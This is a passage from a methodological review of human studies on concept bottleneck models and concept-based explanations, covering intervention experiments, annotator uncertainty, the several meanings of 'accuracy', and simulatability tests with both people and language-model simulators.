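The simple form of the changed-meaning argument fails if the label predictor was trained on true concept labels. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model this way. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the others because its label predictor had not been trained on the model's imperfect scores, but it did best when the program replaced all ten concept scores.

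It also fails if the scores closely match the concepts, since learning from the scores is then much like learning from the concept labels. Koh and colleagues tested the opposite case by training a model with little weight on concept errors. Its scores matched the concepts less well, and correcting them slightly increased its error. Training with corrections can also avoid the problem. Concept embedding models are trained with interventions on randomly chosen concepts, so their label predictors learn to use the corrected values. On the robots, replacing such a model's scores with its own rounded answers lowered accuracy by 16.4 points, but correct answers raised it by 18.0.

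Training the label predictor on true concept labels removes the mismatch between scores and labels, but the labels can still differ from what a person means by a concept. A label predictor trained on CUB's species-level labels has learned what is typical of each species. If a curlew's beak is out of sight and a person enters "no curved beak", that entry will count as evidence against a curlew.

A disappointing intervention doesn't prove that a score's meaning has changed either, because a poorly chosen number for "yes" can also cause poor results. Koh and colleagues found that corrections did not help their jointly trained bird model, whose label predictor took raw scores. Corrections worked better on a version that took probabilities, although its error before any correction was higher (22.4% against 19.9%). For the x-rays, corrections were also less effective when the label predictor was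 a weighted sum, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Annotators who are not sure

Koh and colleagues' program used reference labels that were always definite, but people are often unsure. To find out how models handle this uncertainty, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected a dataset called CUB-S. They asked 89 crowdworkers to describe two bird photographs each, covering 28 properties such as bill shape and wing colour. For each property, a worker selected the plausible options and dragged bars to set the probability of each, which produced 4,984 annotations in total. The researchers chose many of the photographs because existing models tended to get them wrong.

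Collins and colleagues inserted the annotations into trained models afterwards. The workers never saw a model's output, so the experiment shows how models respond to human judgements but not how people behave when they work with a model.

Replacing a model's concept scores with a person's annotations did not reliably improve its output, because some annotations corrected a wrong output but others made a correct one wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

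It is hard to say whether the problem lay in the judgements or the models. Compared with the average labels for each species, workers' small probabilities were too low and their large ones too high. But Collins and colleagues caution that those averages are not definitive. A worker who sees a bird from behind can reasonably divide the probability among several belly colours, even if the species always has a white belly. A reasonable probability of 60% can still cause errors in a label predictor trained mostly on values near 0 or 1.

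Two experiments with CUB's original labels illustrate the difficulty. The workers who made those labels could rate their certainty as "probably", and the researchers had to assign this rating a probability. Their choice sometimes changed the models' accuracy dramatically. Interventions also worked markedly better with labels averaged over a species than with one worker's labels for one photograph. This may be only because averaging removes individual mistakes, but we would also expect it if the label predictors had learned to use concept values as descriptions of the species.

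It also matters which concepts a person misjudges. In the robot experiments in *Measuring What Matters*, a simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

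### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people intervene while they worked on a task. In one study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as melanoma or a harmless growth. A bottleneck model suggested a diagnosis and showed its scores for skin concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which the participants could change with sliders. The model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly.

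In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. One version of the model chose the best move 98.9% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the other version worse. It chose the best move 81.3% of the time, although it still got 96.4% of concept values right.

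| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who could intervene | 12 | 52 |
| People who did | 7 | 23 |
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
| Interventions that look like corrections | 48 | 83 |
| Interventions that changed the model's output | 14 | 29 |

Furby and colleagues counted an intervention as a correction if the person changed the concept only once for that item and moved its value close to 0 or 1. The rest look more like experiments to see how the model would react. Players reversed 60 of their 243 changes, returning the slider to about where it had started. A changed slider therefore doesn't always reflect a judgement about what is in the picture, and accuracy figures that include every change mix corrections with experiments.

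Concept values usually became more accurate after people intervened. The main exception was the better blackjack model, whose values were almost perfect to begin with. The models' outputs often did not improve. In dermatology, they were about as accurate as before or less accurate. In blackjack, the better model's outputs became less accurate, while the worse model's stayed about the same or improved.

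Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models base their decisions on different concepts. They cite *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which asked 30 people which of 28 properties were relevant for identifying the bird in a photograph. A model that used only the properties people selected was less accurate than one that used the same number of properties chosen at random. People often selected general properties such as shape and rarely selected the colour of the nape. Although the participants chose concepts and did not judge their values, the result suggests that people may spend their effort on concepts that make little difference to the model. The small number of changed outputs in the table fits this.

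The structure of the concepts may also have contributed. If every possible total in blackjack is a separate yes-or-no concept, correcting a 15 to a 16 takes two changes. After only one change, the list contains both totals or neither, which no real hand would produce. A change in what a concept means could have the same effect, and the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Dermatologists who intervened got 78.6% of their own diagnoses right, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, but the groups are too small for this difference to be meaningful. They agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6% of the photographs where they intervened and 81.8% of the others. Furby and colleagues infer that intervening helps people to trust the model about as much as its 70% accuracy warrants, but it seems at least as likely that people intervene when they already disagree with the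 model.

In blackjack, players who saw the concepts did better than players who saw only the recommended move. With the better model, they chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6%. The study detected no further improvement when players also intervened on the concepts. Seeing the concepts may already have given players most of the benefit.

### Emails and sparrows

The studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (September 2026) were much larger and included people who had no help. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and the researchers selected the items so that the model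 classified eight of the ten correctly.

They assigned each person to one of four groups. The table shows how often the participants' own answers were correct.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that the person could change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help made people more accurate, with no reliable overall difference between them. But when the model was wrong, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right about 68% of the emails, against 55% for people who saw only the predicted class. For sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the predicted class.

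People who always followed the model would have scored 80%, so the best groups were about three points ahead of the model alone. Being able to change the concepts added almost nothing to scores on average. This could mean that looking for a striped chest helps people more than recomputing the output does.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. The next table describes the behaviour of that group.

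| | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of changes per person | 6.87 | 9.62 |
| Changed a concept the model had wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Changed a concept the model had right | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |
| People who never changed a concept | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |

People evidently recognised some of the model's concept errors, especially for sparrows, but they did not correct most of them. The email concepts were harder to judge. When two of the researchers labelled the items, they initially agreed on 90% of concept values for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails. If the researchers disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", a participant's change may reflect a different reading of the concept rather than a mistake by the participant or the model.

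When the researchers left out the 30 people who never changed a concept, accuracy for sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% of the predicted-class group (p = 0.049). The researchers argue from this that interaction helps, but the exclusion removes passive people from only one group, so the groups are no longer comparable. They acknowledge the problem and reply that the same exclusion produced no similar gain for emails. That is a weak defence, because motivation may matter more in a difficult task. The higher accuracy on items where people changed a concept has a similar weakness, since people chose which items to change.

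### What the label predictor could use

The changed-meaning argument does not apply in its plain form to these models, because their label predictors learned from the concept labels. Those labels were always −1 or 1, whereas the model's own scores could lie anywhere in between. Clicking on a concept set it to −1 or 1, so the person's value was more like the training inputs than the model's score was.

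The display did not show how strong the scores were, although the output depended on their strength. Concepts appeared in blue if the model had detected them and in grey if it had not, and the instructions included a warning that the same combination of colours could lead to different classes. A click could also have a larger effect than people realised. If a concept's score was −0.1, a click raised it to 1, but the screen showed only a change from grey to blue.

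Perfect corrections would have raised the model's accuracy on emails by less than one percentage point over the whole test set. The paper's supplement reports that the label predictor was right 93% of the time when given the dataset's concept labels, and the full model was right 92.3% of the time with its own scores. The lack of benefit for emails is therefore weak evidence about whether people judged the concepts well.

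The sparrow model has a different limitation. If its label predictor was trained on CUB's species-level labels, its training data contained only two different lists of concepts, one for each sparrow. It could learn which species a striped chest indicates, but not whether the chest matters more than the throat. An explanation based on its weights could pass the test of internal reliance and still be poor evidence of how to tell the sparrows apart.

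### Confidence, trust and missing participants

In the sparrow task, people who could change concepts were more confident than people without help (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). Overall trust in the model did not differ reliably between the groups in either study. But people who did change concepts were less inclined than the predicted-class group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. They may have noticed the model's mistakes, or people who doubted the model may have been more likely to change concepts.

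An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data covered items where the model predicted the right class but got some concepts wrong. Among people who could only view the concepts, the odds of a correct answer fell by 28% with each additional error. They did not fall among people who could correct the errors. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), though neither trend was reliable by itself. If the effect is real, interventions can help a person and model working together even when they don't improve the model's output, because a person who can correct a wrong concept is less likely to reject a right answer.

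The sparrow study also lost 196 of its 551 participants because they failed an attention check, and 130 of those were in the group without help. The researchers eventually stopped assigning people at random and filled the groups that were short, but the results were the same for the first 400 people, whom they had assigned randomly. The people who remained in the group without help were probably more attentive than average, so the study may understate how much the model helped.

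## What annotator accuracy does and does not show

Studies of concept-based explanations usually report how accurate people were, but they don't all measure the same thing. In the email experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 83% of the two best groups' answers correctly called an email legitimate or fraudulent. In the user study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, a score computed from the concepts people ticked led to the network's class for 64.8% of photographs. Neither number measures how many concepts people judged correctly.

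### Four quantities called accuracy

| Quantity | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| Labelling accuracy | a person's concept judgements $h$ with the reference labels $c$ |
| Concept agreement | a person's concept judgements $h$ with the model's own concept values $\hat{c}$ |
| Simulation accuracy | the class a person predicts, or the class with the highest score $s_k(h)$, with the model's output $\hat{y}$ |
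| Task accuracy | a person's answer, or the class with the highest score $s_k(h)$, with the true class |

The invented bedroom model shows how much these can differ. Suppose that both photographs show bedrooms, that the reference labels match the answers of the person who ticked "bed", and that a second viewer takes the daybed for a sofa, as the model does.

| Photograph and ticks | Labelling accuracy | Concept agreement | Matches the model's output | Matches the true class |
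| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daybed: bed, window | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | no | yes |
| Daybed: sofa, window | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | yes | no |
| Second photograph: bed | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | yes | yes |

Only the ticks of the viewer with the lowest labelling accuracy describe the model's actual decision, because that viewer makes the same mistake as the model.

Labelling accuracy does say something about concept agreement if we also know how accurate the model's concept values are. On a yes-or-no concept, a person and a model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right in a share $a$ of cases and the model in a share $b$, then

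$$|a + b - 1| \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If the annotator and the model are both right 90% of the time, they agree on between 80% and 100% of cases, or 82% if their errors are independent. An ordinary classifier has no concept values, and therefore no $b$, so even perfect labelling guarantees nothing about what the network represents. If the reference labels are as noisy as CUB's, $a$ partly measures the dataset's mistakes.

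Simulation accuracy and task accuracy are easy to confuse because the same answer is correct for both when the model is right. When the model is wrong and there are only two classes, an answer that is correct for one is incorrect for the other. On the emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right more often than people who saw only its predicted class (68% against 55%), so they gave the model's answer less often (32% against 45%). If the task had been to predict the model's answer, the same data would suggest that concepts made people worse at it. The participants had a reason to choose the true class, since the five most accurate in each group won a £5 bonus.

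### The crowdworker study

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 US-based workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On average, the workers rated their machine learning experience at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation: a weighted sum of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example photographs for each class.

Each group had 25 people, except the 32-concept group, which had 50. People in that group saw five photographs instead of ten because the full set took too long and was overwhelming. Every group therefore produced 250 responses. Half of the photographs showed homes or hotels, and half showed places such as shops, markets and towns.

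People in the concept groups guessed which class the network predicted, using four scores based on their own ticks, "not the model's". The four classes had letters instead of names. People in the example group made the same choice without ticking anything.

The table gives means and standard deviations, with median times. Recall is the share of the concepts in a photograph that participants recognised.

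| Explanation | Concept recall | Prediction of the network's output | Time per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | none | 60.0% ± 30.2 | 11.6 s |

The paper's introduction describes 64.8% as participants' accuracy at predicting the model's output. However, the researchers calculated the figures for the concept groups from the class that scored highest given each participant's ticks, not from the participant's final answer. The two were probably similar, because participants were instructed to choose a scene based on the scores. But the example group ticked nothing, so its 60.0% must come from people's answers. The second-to-last column therefore compares the output of a formula with human guesses.

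The differences in prediction are also small for groups of this size. If the standard deviations describe variation between participants, the 4.8-point gap between 8 concepts and example photographs has a standard error of about 8 points. This is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that concepts offer "little to no advantage". The 14.9-point fall in recall from 8 to 32 concepts is better supported, with a standard error of about 7 points.

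Some missed concepts may reflect disagreements about words. One 32-concept list had separate boxes for "stairs" and "stairway" and for "pot" and "flowerpot". A participant who saw the steps but ticked only one of the two stair boxes could lose recall without overlooking anything. Recall may also improve with practice. In the blackjack study by Furby and colleagues, players' recall eventually rose.

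### What the choice of photographs rules out

Ramaswamy and colleagues left out photographs on which the explanation failed even with the reference labels, because they wanted to know how well people reason with explanations of different lengths. After the main task, they told participants about this selection and that explanations don't always match the network.

The researchers had removed every photograph on which the explanation failed to reproduce the network's output, so a participant whose ticks all matched the reference labels would have scored 100%. The shortfall of about 35 points therefore comes from differences between people's ticks and the reference labels, and from how much weight the explanation gives to the concepts on which they differ. It does not measure how often the explanation fails to reproduce the network's output.

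An explanation with random weights would have the same advantage. With four classes, it would match the network on about a quarter of photographs by chance. Anyone who kept only those photographs and labelled them perfectly would score 100%, even though the weights had nothing to do with the network.

The selection also hides a benefit of longer explanations. Explanations with more concepts reproduce the network's output more often, as participants saw in a chart in the second part of the study. But all groups saw the same photographs, presumably ones on which the 8-, 16- and 32-concept explanations all succeeded. The nearly constant prediction figures therefore don't show that 8 concepts would work as well as 32 on ordinary photographs.

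In that second part, participants chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how often each matched the network. Most (82%) chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. These choices reflect how participants weighed simplicity against fidelity, and are not evidence that the shorter explanations are faithful.

### How recall can fall while prediction holds

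Recall counts every missed concept equally, even though some concepts affect the score far more than others. In one of the study's 32-concept explanations, a skyscraper changed a scene's score by 2.73 and a mountain changed it by 0.07.

In an invented example, an explanation starts with "living room" 2 points ahead of "bedroom". A bed moves the balance 4 points towards "bedroom", a curtain 1 point, a cushion 0.3, and a clock and a book 0.2 each. The photograph contains all five objects, but the short version of the explanation lists only the bed and the curtain.

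| List | Concepts ticked | Recall | Lead of "bedroom" | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | bed, curtain | 100% | 3.0 | bedroom |
| Long | bed, curtain | 40% | 3.0 | bedroom |
| Long | everything except the bed | 80% | −0.3 | living room |

Switching to the long list lowers recall from 100% to 40% without changing the class. The person with 80% recall gets the wrong class because the only concept they missed was the bed. The study's regression penalised large weights, so many of the extra concepts in a longer list probably have small weights like the clock's.

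Recall also doesn't count false ticks. Someone who ticked every box would have 100% recall, and the scores would be the same for every photograph. Annotators could also miss more concepts while making fewer false ticks, which would partly offset the effect of the missed concepts on prediction.

### One hundred unfiltered photographs

Suppose researchers repeated the study with 100 photographs, without filtering them, and the explanation reproduced the model's output on 80 when it used the reference labels. Also suppose the participants' ticks led to the same class on 52 of those 80. On the other 20, where the reference labels led to a different class from the model's, suppose the ticks happened to lead to the model's class on 3.

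| | Reference labels reproduce the output | Reference labels do not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ticks lead to the model's class | 52 | 3 | 55 |
| Ticks lead to another class | 28 | 17 | 45 |

Simulation accuracy is 55%. The filtered design would include only the first column and give 52 out of 80, or 65%. Of the 45 failures, 28 result from labelling differences alone. On the other 17 photographs, the explanation would have failed even with the reference labels.

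In the 3 lucky cases, the participant's error compensates for the explanation's. For example, the reference labels might lead to "bedroom" when the model's output was "living room", but the participant might mistake the bed for a sofa and reach "living room". Perfect labelling would gain the 28 photographs and lose these 3, which would raise the result from 55% to 80%, and only a better explanation could raise it further.

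In general, let $F$ be the explanation's fidelity with reference labels, $r$ the share of its successes that survive people's ticks, and $l$ the share of its failures that their ticks happen to repair. Then

$$\text{simulation accuracy} = F r + (1 - F)\, l$$

Here simulation accuracy is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 55%. The filtered design measures only $r$. If the explanation reproduced the model's output on only 40 photographs, with $r$ and $l$ unchanged, simulation accuracy would fall to 35%, but the filtered design would still give 65%.

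### Controls that would separate the causes

| Control | What it would distinguish |
| --- | --- |
| Use unfiltered photographs, and report separately those on which the reference labels reproduce the model's output | errors of the explanation from differences in labelling |
| Give one group the reference labels already ticked | trouble seeing concepts from trouble using the scores |
| Report people's own answers as well as the class computed from their ticks | what people predict from what the formula predicts |
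| Count false ticks as well as missed concepts | overlooking things from ticking too much |
| Have several people label each photograph using written definitions | oversights from disagreements about words |
| Give one group shuffled weights | information in the explanation from what people would guess anyway |
| Repeat the study with a bottleneck model and record its concept values | different concept values from wrong weights |

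The comparison with shuffled weights has to use unfiltered photographs, because with filtered ones, even shuffled weights would be guaranteed to work if the labels were perfect. Only the last control measures concept agreement. It would also show whether people's errors resemble the model's, which we can't learn from labelling accuracy.

### Predicting a model from its own concepts

Other studies skip the labelling step and test whether an explanation based on the model's internal values helps people predict the model's outputs, a property called simulatability. Recognition errors then no longer limit the score, but the result depends heavily on when people see the explanation.

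In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed participants explanations during the test. Their text classifier learns 20 concepts without human labels and computes its output from those concepts. Participants first classified 20 beer reviews or news articles without help. They then saw an explanation for each text and predicted the classifier's output. The table compares the new classifier with three earlier methods. COCKATIEL and Concept-SHAP extract concepts from an existing model, while ProtoTEx has concepts built in.

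| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-SHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' model | 98.3% | 86.7% |

With 20 texts and three participants per text, each explanation's result should rest on about 60 predictions. The top three results for beer reviews would then be 59, 58 and 57 correct predictions, which are too close to rank the methods. Sun and colleagues also chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time. Someone who always knew the true class but nothing about the model would therefore have a simulation accuracy of 80% to 90%.

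The display showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so participants could often work out the model's output by comparing the contributions. A score of 98.3% shows that the display was readable, but not that people could predict the model's output for a new review. Confidence also didn't rise with accuracy. On beer reviews, it averaged 4.52 without an explanation and 4.45 with the new model's explanation.

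In the *Clarity* (2026) human study, participants instead judged whether a model's prediction was right. They saw only the model's most active concepts, up to 70 of them, in green if they supported the prediction and in red if they opposed it. A wrong prediction can look coherent in such a display, as "living room, because there is a sofa" would for the daybed.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 participants to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can tell the two apart only about 60% of the time, so knowing the subject helps little in predicting a model that is right almost 90% of the time. For 20 training reviews, participants saw an explanation only after guessing and could edit the text to see how the output changed. They saw no explanations for the ten test reviews.

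One of the models was a weighted sum of words, and its explanation highlighted words according to their actual weights, so it was faithful by construction. Yet participants who saw the explanation correctly predicted 54.5% of outputs, compared with 53.1% for those who saw none, and the difference was not significant. Low simulation accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because people may be unable to remember or combine the information it contains.

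The study also shows that people can learn something about a model without getting better at predicting it. For BERT, one group saw word weights from a linear surrogate and a list of its 20 most telling words for each class. Their simulation accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below the 57.1% of people without explanations. But when Arora and colleagues asked participants to edit test reviews to make BERT less confident, this group reversed BERT's output on 31.6% of them, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations.

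### Language models in place of participants

Human studies of this kind are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the participants with language models. A simulator, which they call $\Psi$, reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, an explanation of which concepts matter for each class. It may then see example texts with the explained model's outputs and concepts. Finally, it predicts the model's outputs on new texts without any explanation. Its score is

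$$\text{simulatability} = P\big[\Psi(x) = F(x)\big]$$

where $F(x)$ stands for the explained model's output class. In each set of 40 texts, the explained model was wrong on half. A simulator that always gave the true class would therefore score about 50%, which makes simulation accuracy much easier to distinguish from task accuracy than in the beer-review test.

More than 23,000 runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7. Of five methods for extracting concepts from activations, non-negative matrix factorisation helped the simulator most. It splits activations into parts that can only be added together, not subtracted. Two methods did worse than no explanation. Two other simulators ranked the methods similarly, but the researchers caution that nobody has proved people would rank them the same way.

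When the simulator could see the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because the simulator classified the texts itself. Explanations made a clear difference only after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0".

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found problems with both versions. Simulators that received only the task description and the real class names scored above 70% on several datasets. Half of the texts were model errors, so even a simulator that matched the model on all the other texts would have to reproduce at least 40% of the errors to score 70% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Simulators can evidently do this without any information about the model, perhaps because they and the model misclassify the same ambiguous texts.

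The content of the explanations also made surprisingly little difference when class names were visible. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that class. The average score was 71.2% with either method.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The researchers tested an explanation that used only the class names as concepts, linking "Class_0" to "surgeon", for example. It contained no information about how the model works, but it beat every real method because it gave the simulator the meaning of each label. They recommend including such a baseline, using several simulators, and testing on many of the explained model's errors.

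The same shortcut may have been available to the crowdworkers. Their scenes were labelled only with letters, but participants could infer that a scene was probably a bedroom from an explanation that gave a bed a large positive weight, and more easily from ten example photographs. They could then have predicted the class by recognising the room. This could have affected the 60.0% in the example group, but it could not have directly affected the concept groups' figures, because those came from the ticks.

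### Whether people notice misrepresented concepts

People who compare a model's concepts with a photograph have to notice when the two disagree. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested whether they do, using a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. After each decision, the 33 participants saw five small pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had seen, then rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100.

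Müller varied how the small pictures matched the scene. For example, if the scene showed someone walking on the tracks, a precise concept showed five people walking on tracks.

| Concept | Example for someone walking on the tracks | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
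| Wrong relation | people walking on, beside or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | people in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants noticed mismatches and penalised those involving the tracks most heavily. But they rated a consistently wrong action about the same as a reasonable generalisation. Only about 35% to 37% of their descriptions of the imprecise concepts mentioned an action, so many participants may not have noticed what the people in the pictures were doing. Others complained that the pictures were too varied, which suggests they noticed the generalisation and disliked it.

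If people check a real model's concepts in the same way, they will mostly catch errors in the concepts they consider important. The model might give a large weight to a concept they consider less important, such as whether someone is standing or walking, and an error in that concept could change its output without attracting much attention.

Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. Irrelevant concepts received an average of 44.3 when participants agreed that a scene was dangerous, compared with 40.7 for precise concepts when they disagreed with that decision. This was partly because the instructions let participants decide how to combine the quality of the decision with that of the concepts.

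The AI did not exist, and Müller assembled the pictures by hand, so there was no internal process for the concepts to represent, faithfully or not. The ratings measure how plausible the concepts seemed next to the scene. To test whether people can detect unfaithful concepts, a study would need to use a real model with known concept values and weights, and show participants the true values in some trials and altered ones in others.
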